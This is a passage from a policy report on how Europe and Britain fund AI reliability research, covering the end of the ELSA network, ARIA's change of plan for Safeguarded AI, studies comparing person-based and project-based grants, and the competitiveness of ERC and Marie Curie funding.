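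### When ELSA's grant ended

ELSA was due to end in August 2025. The network asked for at least one more year in its first progress report, and the Commission agreed. Engel announced the extension in a press release on 17 June 2025, less than eleven weeks before the original end date. Partners may have heard earlier, but a postdoc who first learned of it from the press release had probably already begun looking for another job.

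The extra year seems to have come without extra EU money. University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* lists the longer duration with an unchanged budget of €7,434,058.75. An extension like this helps partners that have money left, for instance because they hired late, but a partner that hired a postdoc for 36 months on the first day has no money to pay her in month 37. On the assumptions above, the same €10 million spread over four years would pay for 27 people instead of 36. The UK's national funder, UKRI, had underwritten the British partners' shares separately. University of Birmingham's *ELSA* still gives August 2025 as the end of its part, though the entry may be out of date.

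ELSA's grant ended on 31 August 2026. In April, Angelov had listed what might follow. ELSA's researchers were part of ELLIOT, a project already running on AI models that combine text, images and other data. They also had one EU bid under review, were negotiating a grant called ELLE from the EU's Marie Curie programme for training researchers, and were preparing a bid to the German research ministry. According to ELLIS, ELLIOT has €25 million for 30 organisations until June 2029, far more than ELSA had. But its main purpose is to build models, so a specialist in attacks on neural networks who moves there may spend most of her time on other work.

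Nobody seems to have published where ELSA's staff went, though the programme ended only five weeks ago and it is early to expect an answer. The professors had permanent posts before ELSA and still have them. CISPA can use its own budget to keep some people. Partners with a single ELSA post are more likely to have let someone go.

### Confiance.ai

France built its programme, Confiance.ai, around industry. The programme began in 2021 under the national AI strategy and ran for about four years, with a budget in the tens of millions of euros. It dealt with AI in critical systems such as aircraft, cars and industrial plants, where a manufacturer must show that a product is safe before selling it. IRT SystemX, a technology institute near Paris funded jointly by the state and industry, coordinated the work. Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales took part, as did the public research bodies CEA and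 Inria. The partners developed a common method for specifying, testing and documenting AI components, with software tools to support each step.

When the programme ended, partners set up the European Trustworthy AI Association to maintain the method and the tools. This is sensible because software from research projects often stops working once nobody has the job of updating it. However, an association like this does not take over the salaries of a research programme's staff.

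The end of Confiance.ai probably still put fewer jobs at risk than the end of ELSA, because many participants already had permanent jobs at companies and state institutes. An engineer at Thales could return to a product team, and a permanent researcher at Inria could choose her next subject. These participants could keep their jobs without continuing to work on reliable AI, and there seems to be no count of how many still work on it. Doctoral students and temporary engineers did not have this job security.

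### Safeguarded AI and its change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors a budget and wide freedom to spend it. One director, David Dalrymple, received £59 million for Safeguarded AI. In the original plan, an AI system would propose a solution, such as a schedule for an energy network, along with a proof that the solution met a safety specification. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof and let the solution through only if the proof was valid. ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to produce the solutions, and applications. It pays teams in universities, companies and non-profits, which employ their own staff.

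Almost a third of the money was for the machine-learning part. ARIA (2025) first offered to fund up to five teams of one or two full-time staff for three and a half months to write full proposals. The winner would receive a single £18 million grant to run the entire research agenda. The winner had to be a new non-profit organisation or one attached to an existing body. Bids were due on 1 October 2025.

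ARIA then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November, Dalrymple says that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that companies would soon build most of the needed abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the bids. When he mentioned this, the agency's technology chief asked why they did not stop immediately. The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

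Stopping looks right as a research decision, because a new organisation would have spent years and £18 million on skills that the next commercial models might provide anyway. ARIA lost little, since the preparatory phase had paid for at most 35 person-months of work ($5 \times 2 \times 3.5$). The teams lost more, because a serious bid meant planning a new institution, with a board, security rules and people willing to leave their jobs for it. Other applicants could enter the second round without any paid preparation.

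The money stayed in AI reliability after the change. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still gives the budget as £59 million, and the programme now puts more weight on tools for mathematical proof and on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's first candidate for a demonstration is a firewall (a program that filters network traffic) with a proof that it works as specified. The change may well have benefited verification specialists at the expense of people in machine learning. ARIA also merged the original applications work into a new strand, but it is unclear what happened to the teams already working on it, or how many people from the cancelled competition stayed in the field.

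The new cybersecurity funding offers even less basis for a career. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a specialist group attacks what they have built. ARIA reviews new applications every quarter, but may fund nobody in a given round or close the call early. This suits a company or an established laboratory that can put people on the task for a while, but a university that would first have to hire someone can promise that person very little.

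### The 2026 call on secure AI

Horizon Europe still funds the field through time-limited projects, as it did with ELSA. The SecureAI call opened on 3 March 2026 and closed on 15 September. *Horizon Europe*, a guide from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, lists a budget of €21.2 million for four or five projects of about three years, which works out at €4.2 to €5.3 million each. In a consortium of ten, each partner would receive an average of €140,000 to €180,000 a year including overheads, enough for one or two researchers.

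The topics overlap with ELSA's. The Commission wants models that withstand hostile inputs, better ways to detect poisoned training data, and methods for training and using AI without exposing private data. A specialist from ELSA's first or second work package could apply with much the same work, but colleagues who studied human oversight would struggle to fit in.

The dates are a problem even for those who fit. If the Commission takes the full time allowed, applicants will learn the result in mid-February 2027 and sign by mid-May. A researcher whose contract ended with ELSA on 31 August 2026 would wait eight and a half months for the grant to be signed, and her group might not win it. In American medical laboratories, funding gaps of little more than a month were enough to lose people.

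Other EU projects could employ some of them in the meantime. *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), published by HaDEA, the agency that manages the digital part of the programme, describes six. TRUMAN works on resistance to attacks on security and privacy, FAITH on a method for assessing whether an AI system deserves trust, and AIXPERT and EXTRA-BRAIN both on AI that can explain its results. Four of the six test their work in healthcare. But a researcher who moves between these projects usually has to change employer, and often country, to continue similar work.

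### Do EU calls leave researchers behind?

The timing would matter less if specialists could count on another funding call in their subject. The most relevant evidence comes from health research, where Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, classified 26,510 projects by whether they dealt with basic biology, treatment, diagnosis, risks in the population or health policy. They compared EU consortium grants with American NIH grants for 2008 to 2014 and for 2015 to 2021.

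The EU's projects were spread fairly evenly over most of the categories in the first period, but in the second, less than 5% were mainly basic biology and more than a third concerned health management and policy. The trend continued in the early years of Horizon Europe, when words such as "stakeholder" and "guideline" replaced "cell" and "drug" as typical of project descriptions. The mix of NIH P01 grants, for which groups of researchers propose their own subjects, changed little between the two periods, with basic biology's share falling from 72% to 67%.

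A computer program sorted the projects and agreed with experts on 82% of a sample, so small differences are unreliable. The EU's shift is far too large to be explained by sorting errors.

Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues compared whole portfolios and did not follow individual researchers, so their figures do not show how many sought a second grant on the same topic or how many won one. People who fund and study research sometimes conclude that EU researchers are less likely than American ones to win such a grant. This is plausible, since a cell biologist who won an EU grant in 2010 would have found far fewer suitable calls in 2018. But Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues also found that publications changed much less than project descriptions, and that basic biology stayed central in the papers from EU projects. Some scientists probably described their work in the language of the new calls and continued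 much of their earlier work.

AI reliability has been luckier so far, as the overlap between ELSA and SecureAI shows. But two calls five years apart are too few to establish a pattern, and the EU's next research programme starts in 2028 with new priorities.

### The case for project grants

Accountability is one good reason for funders to keep using project grants despite all this. When a ministry gives an institute a yearly budget, outsiders often see little more than the total. With ELSA, anybody can look up that Pluribus One, a small security company in Sardinia, received €81,250 for its part in a described project with an end date. If a partner does not do the work, the Commission can refuse to pay for it. This protects taxpayers, although it works better against idleness than against mediocre research. ELSA's first progress report describes one work package after another as going to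 plan, which a project producing mediocre research could also have reported.

Project grants also give newcomers a chance. An institute with a fixed budget spends most of it on the people it already employs, whom it may have hired to work on the problems of fifteen years ago. A call for proposals reopens the competition every few years to small firms as well as universities, and to countries without a famous laboratory. In practice access is more limited, because building a good consortium takes contacts. The fifteen institutions that ELSA added after its extension were all ELLIS affiliates, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Expands*. In ELSA's first call for small companies, 81 applied and six won. Even so, twelve firms that had no part in the original grant received some of the money, which would not have happened if the budget had been reserved for permanent staff.

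For a government, the strongest attraction of a time-limited programme may be that it can choose the problem researchers work on. Academics otherwise tend to work on what their field rewards, which may not be what a regulator or a hospital needs. The health study shows that calls can substantially change a research portfolio within a few years, even if the papers follow more slowly. A government worried about poisoned training data can publish a call and have several teams working on the problem about a year and a half later. Persuading professors with secure posts to change subject could take much longer, and in AI the problem may have changed by then.

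Finally, a project can end, which matters more in AI reliability than in most fields because the methods are unproven and the systems under study keep changing. ARIA could drop an £18 million plan after a few conversations because it had not yet built an institute or hired permanent staff to carry it out. If it had, the staff would have had good reason to argue that their work was still needed, and some would have made a persuasive case.

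Horizon Europe has much less of this advantage than ARIA. Dalrymple stopped a line of work because he judged it no longer worth the money. ELSA's grant ended because its term ran out, after the Commission had praised the network and extended it. An end date closes failed projects without a dispute, but it also closes successful ones, and the partners then have to rebuild them with whatever the next call offers.

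These arguments justify limiting how long a project runs, but they are weaker reasons to limit how long a researcher is employed. A university with two permanent verification specialists could bid for SecureAI, account for every euro, and change direction when the project ended, without dismissing either of them. It would have to pay their salaries between projects and bear the risk that their skills go out of date, which now falls mostly on postdocs.

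## Does funding people work better? The Howard Hughes comparison and later studies

Person-based grants are the usual proposal for keeping specialists when projects end. Supporters expect them to lead to better papers, riskier work and fewer departures. Most studies measure only one or two of these outcomes, and hardly any measure whether people stay.

Supporters of funding people most often cite *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), a study of American biomedicine. It compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit organisation, with similar scientists who relied on NIH grants. The RAND Journal of Economics published the final version in 2011.

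### Two ways to fund a biologist

The usual NIH grant, the R01, pays for a specific project described in the application. Applicants have to plan experiments years ahead, and review panels often want preliminary results, so many scientists propose work that is already well advanced. In 2007 the average R01 was worth $225,000 a year, before overheads.

Howard Hughes funds "people, not projects". Each university can nominate only a few scientists, and scientists cannot apply themselves. Howard Hughes employs those it selects, but they continue to work at their own universities, typically with a group of 10 to 25 people. They can drop an approach that isn't working and move the money to another.

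| | NIH R01 grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 to 5 years | usually 5 years |
| Purpose | a described project | research of the scientist's choice |
| Renewal | long list of results and a detailed proposal | five best papers, a short plan and an oral defence |
| Feedback | written comments of varying quality | criticism from leading scientists, annual meetings |
| After a failed renewal | money stops | money tapers off over two years |

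The limit of five papers matters because the typical investigator published 25 in the first five years, so a sixth paper that is solid but unremarkable does not help her get renewed.

The first review was as lenient as its reputation suggested. It ended 15.5% of appointments, and the number and quality of an investigator's papers made no measurable difference to the outcome. The second review ended 28.3% of the remaining appointments, and an investigator's papers counted heavily. At these rates, about 61 of every 100 investigators kept their funding through both reviews.

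### Why tolerance of failure might help

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Four years later he had good evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. By his own account, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the evidence had come too late.

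Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists behind the Howard Hughes study, has a theory of why so few scientists take such a gamble. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a scientist has a familiar method that produces a modest result, worth 1, in every grant period. She could try a new approach instead, which has a 0.4 chance of working. If it works, it produces 2 in every period. If it fails, she gets nothing in the first period and returns to the familiar method. When the funder tolerates that failure, trying the new approach over $n$ periods has an expected value of

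$$0.4 \times 2n + 0.6\,(n-1) = 1.4n - 0.6$$

Over $n$ periods, the familiar method yields $n$. The new approach is worth 0.8 over one period, so she should avoid it if she has only one. Over two periods it is worth 2.2, compared with 2 for the familiar method, and over five it is worth 6.4, compared with 5.

If the funder drops anyone who has nothing to show after the first period, the new approach is worth only $0.8n$, which is less than $n$ however long the funding could have lasted. In this example, a longer horizon encourages exploration only if the scientist keeps the funding after a bad start.

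Manso's model adds conditions. The funder has to reward long-run success, since a scientist who is safe from dismissal might otherwise do very little. It also has to promise in advance to keep her after a poor first period, even if dropping her looks sensible by then. Good feedback helps too, because she can abandon bad ideas sooner. The model predicts more exploration under these conditions, but it does not predict better results.

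### Finding a fair comparison

The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They already had outstanding records, so comparing them with average NIH grant holders would mostly have shown that the institute picked strong scientists. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. Similar panels had chosen the prize winners, but the prizes were worth only about a third of a typical R01 grant, so the winners still needed NIH grants to run a laboratory.

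The Howard Hughes scientists were nevertheless ahead before their appointment, with an average of 8.5 papers among the most cited 1% in the life sciences, against 3.7 for the prize winners. The team therefore estimated each scientist's probability $p$ of selection from earlier papers, NIH funding, career age, sex and type of laboratory. It dropped four Howard Hughes scientists who had no equal among the prize winners, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of an appointment. Each of the remaining 348 prize winners then counted with a weight proportional to

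$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A prize winner with a 50% chance of selection gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance gets a weight of about 0.11. This weighting makes the prize winners resemble the Howard Hughes scientists on everything the team could record. In its preferred estimate, the team also compared changes over time, as in the funding-gap study, to remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as talent or ambition.

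### Better papers, with more money

Appointment raised the number of papers, and raised it most among the papers that other scientists cited most.

| Effect of appointment on the number of papers | Unweighted comparison of the groups | Unweighted change over time | Weighted change over time (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +52% | +19% | +39% |
| Most cited 25% | +67% | +24% | +31% |
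| Most cited 5% | +108% | +34% | +55% |
| Most cited 1% | +162% | +44% | +97% |

People usually quote the 97% figure, but only 69 Howard Hughes scientists remained in the comparison, so the estimate's 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 23% to 215%. All three methods found an improvement, but its true size could be modest or very large.

The two groups performed much the same for three years after the appointments, and the gap appeared only after four or five. A funder that judged such a scheme after three years, a normal project term, would have concluded that it made no difference.

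Howard Hughes scientists also had much larger budgets than NIH-funded scientists, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. The study therefore cannot show how much the same extra money would have achieved through ordinary R01 grants, which a ministry with a fixed budget would need to know.

### Riskier work

Azoulay and colleagues counted flops as well as successes, defining a flop as a paper that ranked lower in citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. They found 35% more flops among Howard Hughes scientists. They took this as a sign of risk-taking, because if the panel had merely picked rising stars, those scientists should have had fewer flops.

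This evidence is weakened by the fact that Howard Hughes scientists published more papers of every kind. In the weighted comparisons, they published 31% to 37% more flops, but also about 26% more papers overall. The share of papers that flopped therefore rose only slightly, and with numbers this small it may not have risen at all.

The subjects of the papers are better evidence. After their appointment, Howard Hughes scientists reused about 10% fewer of their old keywords than the prize winners did. They also worked on somewhat newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited them. NIH panels gave worse scores to the grant applications these scientists still submitted, perhaps because their ideas had become less conventional, or perhaps because they put less work into applications they no longer needed.

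### What selection could still explain

The weights correct only for recorded differences between the scientists. If the Howard Hughes panels could recognise scientists who were about to branch out before their papers showed it, the same people might have done equally well on NIH money. Azoulay and colleagues reply that similar panels had chosen the prize winners, which makes it less likely that the Howard Hughes panels had this ability but does not rule it out.

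Students and postdocs also choose which laboratories to join, and ambitious ones probably sought out the Howard Hughes laboratories. The 73 Howard Hughes scientists trained 83 people who later won early-career prizes, more than one each on average, while the 393 prize winners trained 90. Some of the better papers must be due to these young researchers. If so, that part of the gain came at the expense of other laboratories.

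Even if selection explains none of the difference, the appointment combined long funding, freedom, a lenient first review, good advice and a great deal of money. The study makes a good case that this package helped scientists of this rank, but it cannot show which part helped. It also doubts that a public agency could copy all of it. Leading scientists have little time to review more people, and an agency can defend funding a project to a parliament more easily than taking a risk on a person.

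### Does a longer grant change anything by itself?

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham looked separately at two parts of the package, length and money. They surveyed professors at the 150 American universities with the most research funding and offered each a hypothetical grant for research of their choice. The grants varied randomly in amount, up to $2 million, and in length, up to ten years. The professors said how the grant would change their work, for instance whether they would take on riskier projects or work faster.

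With longer grants, professors of every rank were less inclined to hurry, but only tenured professors, who have permanent posts, became more willing to take risks. This fits the example above, where a longer horizon doesn't help someone who cannot survive a bad start. A tenured professor still has a job if a risky project fails, but an assistant professor who needs results before her tenure decision gains little from a grant that runs beyond it. The Howard Hughes scientists all had tenure or were on the way to it, so that study provides little evidence about anyone else.

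The survey did not include postdocs, but a verification specialist on a two-year contract in Munich is probably no more willing to take risks than an American assistant professor. A longer project grant to her principal investigator might change nothing for her, because the university could still hire her for two years at a time. A grant that pays her own salary gives her some job security, which the survey's hypothetical grants left unchanged. On this evidence, a funder that wants risky work from young researchers should offer a route to a permanent post along with the longer grant.

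All the effects were small. Making a grant 15% to 30% longer or larger changed the share of professors who chose a given strategy by one or two percentage points. Larger grants also made professors more likely to expand their existing work and less likely to take new directions.

Myers and Tham also estimated what a longer grant is worth to the people who receive it. They assumed that a grant of amount $A$ and duration $D$ has the value

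$$v = \alpha A^{\gamma} D^{1-\gamma}$$

and found a $\gamma$ of about 0.8. An extra 1% of money is therefore worth about four times as much as an extra 1% of time. On average, professors would give up about $50,000 to have a grant for another year. For the median real grant in their data, $300,000 over three years, the formula gives only about $21,000.

Professors may care so little about the length of a grant because most already have a salary and expect to win other grants. Researchers whose jobs end with the grant would presumably give up more money for a longer one. The results also come from a questionnaire, and people may misjudge how they would behave with real money. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant matters more for who applies than for what the winners do.

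### Does it pay to give more to fewer people?

Person-based schemes usually give large sums to a small number of winners. To see what extra money achieves, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, matched the grants of 12,720 researchers in Québec with their publications. In health and the social sciences, a fifth of the researchers had received about 80% of the money. The team fitted the equation

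$$\ln Q = \ln \alpha + \beta \ln K$$

where $K$ is a researcher's annual funding and $Q$ her output. If $\beta$ is below 1, output grows more slowly than funding. The results are easier to read as the extra output that goes with twice the money.

| Extra output with twice the funding | Articles, all researchers | Articles, without outliers | Highly cited articles, all researchers | Highly cited articles, without outliers |
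|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 19% | 32% | 18% | 56% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 25% | 90% | 18% | 133% |
| Social sciences | 14% | 56% | 6% | 30% |

Mongeon and colleagues conclude that a larger number of smaller grants would produce more research. Their figures support this for health. In the natural sciences and engineering, the result depends heavily on 60 of 3,142 researchers. Without these outliers, the number of articles rose almost in proportion to funding, and the number of highly cited articles rose faster. The best-funded people in this group were often deans and heads of department, who may have put their names on applications for research that colleagues did.

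The study also does not show that money caused the output, since it does not account for age, role or team size. Its most useful finding for AI reliability may be that the engineering curves, drawn without the outliers, began to fall at around 300,000 Canadian dollars a year. The typical ELSA partner received far less than that from the EU. Diminishing returns are a reason not to give many grants to a few famous professors, but they hardly apply to a group of three.

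### When a narrow win decides a career

A Dutch study came closer to a fair test of a person-based grant. The Dutch research council awards Veni grants of up to €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a doctorate, and judges both the applicant and the proposal. A committee ranks the applications and funds them from the top until the money runs out. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants just above the funding cutoff with those just below it, who had nearly identical scores. Luck largely decided which of them got funded, so selection is much less of a problem than in the Howard Hughes study.

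| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the Veni itself, but they did not publish more papers or receive more citations. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that funding people automatically leads to better papers. However, a Veni is much smaller than a Howard Hughes appointment, and some of the losers surely found other funding.

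Bol and colleagues call this pattern a Matthew effect, after the gospel verse in which those who have are given more. It occurs partly because winners apply again more often. In Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*, Bol recommends that funders encourage near-winners to try again and reconsider how much weight they give earlier grants.

Encouragement alone would probably not be enough in the Netherlands. Of the narrow losers who applied for a mid-career grant, 25% won one, compared with 44% of the narrow winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their success rate, about 15% of all narrow losers would have won a grant, still far below the 26% of all narrow winners who did. A reply in ESB, a Dutch economics journal, rejects the idea that more applications from losers would solve the problem and argues that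 the council should stop treating earlier grants as a sign of quality and pay more attention to the research idea.

A later replication with 109,624 applications to six funders in Austria, Britain, Luxembourg and Canada found a much smaller effect. Near the funding cutoff, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers went on to win a later grant, a difference that could be due to chance. Winners were more likely to apply again, but reviewers did not clearly favour them. The Dutch gap may therefore be unusually large. The replication did not track people across funders, so an Austrian postdoc who lost in Vienna and then won a grant in Zurich counts as someone who stopped applying.

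Giving up on grant applications can be reasonable. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) cites an Australian estimate that a proposal takes 38 working days and fails 79% of the time. At that rate, researchers spend about 180 working days on proposals for every grant they win. A postdoc with a year left on her contract might do better to spend that time applying for jobs.

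### Project grants and freer money in Europe

European researchers have mostly studied this question through interviews and case studies, which are better at showing how funding changes research than at measuring the size of the change. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* (Franssen, Scholten and colleagues, 2018) uses eight cases of funding in successful Dutch research groups to compare project grants with prizes, which winners can spend largely as they like.

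Groups with prize money changed their spending as their research developed. They invested in their wider organisation, which had effects beyond any one project, and departed further from the usual methods of their field. An AI group might use such money to keep an engineer who maintains its verification software, a job that rarely fits into a project plan. Franssen and colleagues argue that the growing dominance of project grants is a problem for new kinds of research.

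Eight cases are too few to show how common these differences are. The prize winners were also already successful, and successful scientists can often take liberties that others cannot. The study is most convincing on how groups used the money, but it does not measure whether the papers were better or whether staff stayed.

Laudel and Glaser (2014) reached a similar conclusion from projects that the European Research Council had funded with long individual grants. They found that some research is important for a field but hard to fund with ordinary project grants. Another study, of groups in four fields, found that generous excellence funding made the groups more independent of their institutions, and that even five years of it was too short for some. These studies show that more flexible funding allows different work, but not how often that work succeeds.

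### Who stayed, and does biomedicine carry over to AI?

The Howard Hughes study does not measure retention, because too few of its scientists left research to make a comparison possible. They held professorships at major universities and could rely on NIH grants if their Howard Hughes appointment ended. The later studies don't measure retention either. Myers and Tham asked researchers about their plans, and Mongeon and colleagues counted papers.

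The rise in full professorships from 19% to 28% reported by Bol and colleagues is the closest evidence, but it does not show that Veni grants kept more people in research. The number of Dutch chairs hardly depends on who wins a Veni, so a narrow winner may have taken a post that would otherwise have gone to somebody equally good. Bol and colleagues also found that leaving academia or the country did not explain why the losers applied less often.

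The funding-gap study of NIH laboratories did track people who left research, but it did not cover person-based grants. No study seems to have tracked AI reliability researchers under either person-based or project-based funding.

The findings on paper quality may not carry over to AI either. Thelwall and colleagues compared the quality scores of 113,877 British articles and found that those with outside funding scored higher in every field, most clearly in health research. They could not separate the effect of the money from funders' selection of good researchers. A biologist without a grant often cannot run an experiment, while a specialist in formal verification may need little beyond her salary, so the length of the grant may matter more to her than its size. A researcher who tests large language models is closer to the biologist because she has to pay for computing.

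Citations are also a poorer guide to the value of research in this field. A proof method that makes automatic brakes safer may matter a great deal to a few engineers yet attract fewer citations than a new attack on a popular chatbot.

The fast pace of AI is a reason both for and against funding people rather than projects. The benefits of a Howard Hughes appointment took four or five years to appear, and several generations of AI models are released in that time, so a funder might not want to wait. But a researcher who can change her plan without permission gains most in a field where plans go out of date as quickly as ARIA's did.

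Pay is the other difference. AI specialists generally have better offers from companies than biologists do, and a secure grant would not change that.

The two-year taper might be the part of the Howard Hughes programme most worth copying. It gives an investigator who fails a review time to find other money before she has to dismiss anyone. Nobody has measured the taper's effect on its own, but two years would easily cover the wait between ELSA and a SecureAI grant. Horizon Europe does not cover salaries after a project's end date, so the EU would have to change that rule or pay for the taper separately.

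## Long grants to individual researchers: the European Research Council

The EU already funds individual researchers through the European Research Council (ERC), which it set up in 2007 to support projects that scientists devise themselves, in any subject. The ERC's budget for 2021 to 2027 is more than €16 billion. A verification specialist can apply without joining a consortium or waiting for a call for proposals on AI, and a grant lets her lead her own group for about five years. But her chances of winning are poor, and the people she hires get much less security than she does.

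### How an ERC grant works

The ERC's main grants are divided by career stage. Starting Grants are for people who finished their doctorates up to ten years ago, Consolidator Grants for mid-career researchers and Advanced Grants for established ones. A Starting Grant normally pays up to €1.5 million over at most five years, according to UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition*. Advanced Grants average about €2.5 million.

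One principal investigator applies on behalf of a host institution, which can be any public or private research organisation in the EU or an associated country. She doesn't have to work there or live in Europe when she applies. If she wins the grant, the host manages the money, while she chooses the team and leads the research.

Panels of scientists judge ERC proposals only on excellence, both of the project and of the person, and look first at how ambitious the project is. In a call like the one that led to ELSA, reviewers also score the expected impact and the plan for carrying out the work. An ERC grant therefore combines funding a person with funding a project. The applicant has to describe a project, as she would for the NIH, but she chooses the subject and can adjust the plan as results come in.

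A grantee can move her grant to another institution in the EU or an associated country if the ERC and the new host agree. Suppose a verification researcher in Vienna has three years of funding left when a university in Saarbrücken offers her a chair. She can take the remaining money with her, so her current university has a reason to make her a better offer. She can't take it to Berkeley, which makes the grant one of the few kinds of funding that directly reward staying in Europe. Her postdocs have no such right, so if she moves, they have to follow her or hope that her old university finds other money for them.

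### The Plus grant

In June 2026 the ERC opened a competition for a much larger award. The European Research Council's guide for applicants, *ERC Plus Grant*, sets the maximum at €7 million over four to seven years, with no reduction for shorter projects. One winner could receive almost as much as the EU gave all nineteen of ELSA's funded partners. After overheads, €7 million over seven years leaves €800,000 a year, enough for about ten researchers at the €75,000 each assumed for ELSA, compared with three on a Starting Grant.

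The proposed work has to go beyond anything a regular ERC grant could support. Applicants may be at any career stage, but their past achievements count for more than in the other schemes. One set of panels reads a short proposal, and a different set interviews the applicants who pass. Winners must spend at least 30% of their working time on the project and at least half of their total working time in the EU or an associated country, so they could keep a part-time post in America.

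A researcher can hold a Plus grant only once. According to UKRO's *ERC Plus Grants*, people who already have an ERC grant can apply only after completing it. This rule creates a funding gap. A researcher whose grant ended in August 2026 could apply by the 2 September deadline, but the ERC will not announce the winners until spring 2027.

The ERC expects to make about 30 awards a year. Marek Kwiek, who studies higher education in Poznań, called the scheme "a nice gesture" in Times Higher Education's *ERC banks on new ‘super grants’ to attract top researchers* (2026), but said that so few awards could not make a meaningful difference in a region with several hundred thousand publishing scientists. He expects the scheme to support more than 100 principal investigators and hundreds of team members eventually. Even if the pilot became permanent and every grant ran for seven years, only about 210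 people would hold one at any time.

Kwiek's objection is even stronger for a single field. Twenty-eight panels make the first selection, and computer science has one of them. If the awards were spread evenly, all of computer science would get about one a year, and AI reliability perhaps one every few years. There are no quotas, so AI reliability could get more than that or nothing. A group of ten with seven years of funding would help a field this small considerably, but no government could plan on getting one.

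Marco Seeber, a professor at the University of Agder in Norway, raised a different objection in the same article. He cited research that found ERC funding helped winners obtain further grants but had a more modest effect on their scientific output. The Dutch Veni grants had a similar result. Seeber would rather see structural changes to European research careers than another competition with a low success rate.

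### Marie Curie fellowships

A postdoc who doesn't yet want to lead a group can apply for a Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowship, which pays for a research project at a host institution, usually for up to two years. Fellows normally have to move to another country, so a specialist in Vienna could use the fellowship to stay in Europe, but not to stay with her current group.

| | ERC Starting Grant | ERC Plus Grant | Marie Curie postdoctoral fellowship |
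|---|---|---|---|
| Money | up to €1.5 million | up to €7 million | about €250,000 on average |
| Length | up to 5 years | 4 to 7 years | usually up to 2 years |
| Employer | host institution | host institution | host institution |
| Renewal | none; the holder can apply for another ERC grant | none; one per lifetime | none |
| When the money ends | host or another funder has to pay | host or another funder has to pay | host or another funder has to pay |
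| Who stayed | no figures for AI reliability | no winners yet | most non-EU fellows stay in Europe, according to the EU's research commissioner |

The commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, made that claim in The Brussels Times' *Record-breaking demand for EU research fellowships as competition soars*. She gave no percentage, and someone who stays in Europe could still leave research, for example to work at a bank.

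### One applicant in twenty

Competition for all these grants has grown quickly. The ERC's latest Starting Grant call, which closed in October 2026, drew 7,710 applications, 60% more than the year before. The planned budget meanwhile fell from €705 million to €594 million.

| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting Grant 2026 | 4,807 | 421 | 8.8% |
| Starting Grant 2027 | 7,710 | about 373 | 4.8% |
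| Advanced Grant 2026 | 3,458 | about 294 | 8.5% |
| Plus Grant 2026 | 198 | about 30 | 15% |
| Marie Curie postdoctoral fellowships 2026 | 21,627 | about 1,600 | 7.4% |

The first row is a final result, and the rest are projections from planned budgets. The Marie Curie rate should be slightly higher than shown, because the European Commission raised the budget for this call from €399 million to €434 million (*Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions*, 2026). At the same average cost, that would pay for about 1,740 fellowships, or 8% of applicants. The Plus grant has the highest success rate, probably because only people with outstanding records applied.

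Part of the rise in Starting Grant applications comes from a change in the rules. Researchers used to be eligible from two to seven years after the doctorate, but can now apply from the day they finish until ten years later. In ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, Mari Moora, a vice-rector at the University of Tartu and former ERC reviewer, also attributes the rise to AI. She thinks AI largely wrote many of the proposals she read in the previous round, and that these were dull and short of ideas. In her view, a good proposal has about the same chance of funding as before.

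That is a little too optimistic. Even if none of the 2,903 additional applications had a chance, the other 4,807 would be competing for 373 grants. Their success rate would be 7.8%, compared with 8.8% the year before and, according to EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*, 12.2% the year before that. Some of the newly eligible applicants must also be good.

Applying also takes a lot of time. If an ERC proposal takes 38 working days, as in the Australian estimate, applicants to the latest call spent about 293,000 working days, or 785 for each grant awarded. That is more than three years of one person's work for five years of funding. The estimate comes from a different system, and applicants can reuse some of what they write, but even half as much time would be a large waste.

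The timing is also bad for a specialist whose contract is about to end. The 2026 Marie Curie call closed on 9 September, nine days after ELSA's grant ended. According to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026), applicants will hear in mid-February, and the first projects can start in April 2027. A postdoc whose job ended when ELSA's grant did would wait at least seven months for a fellowship, with about a one in twelve chance of getting it.

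### Choose Europe: newcomers and people already here

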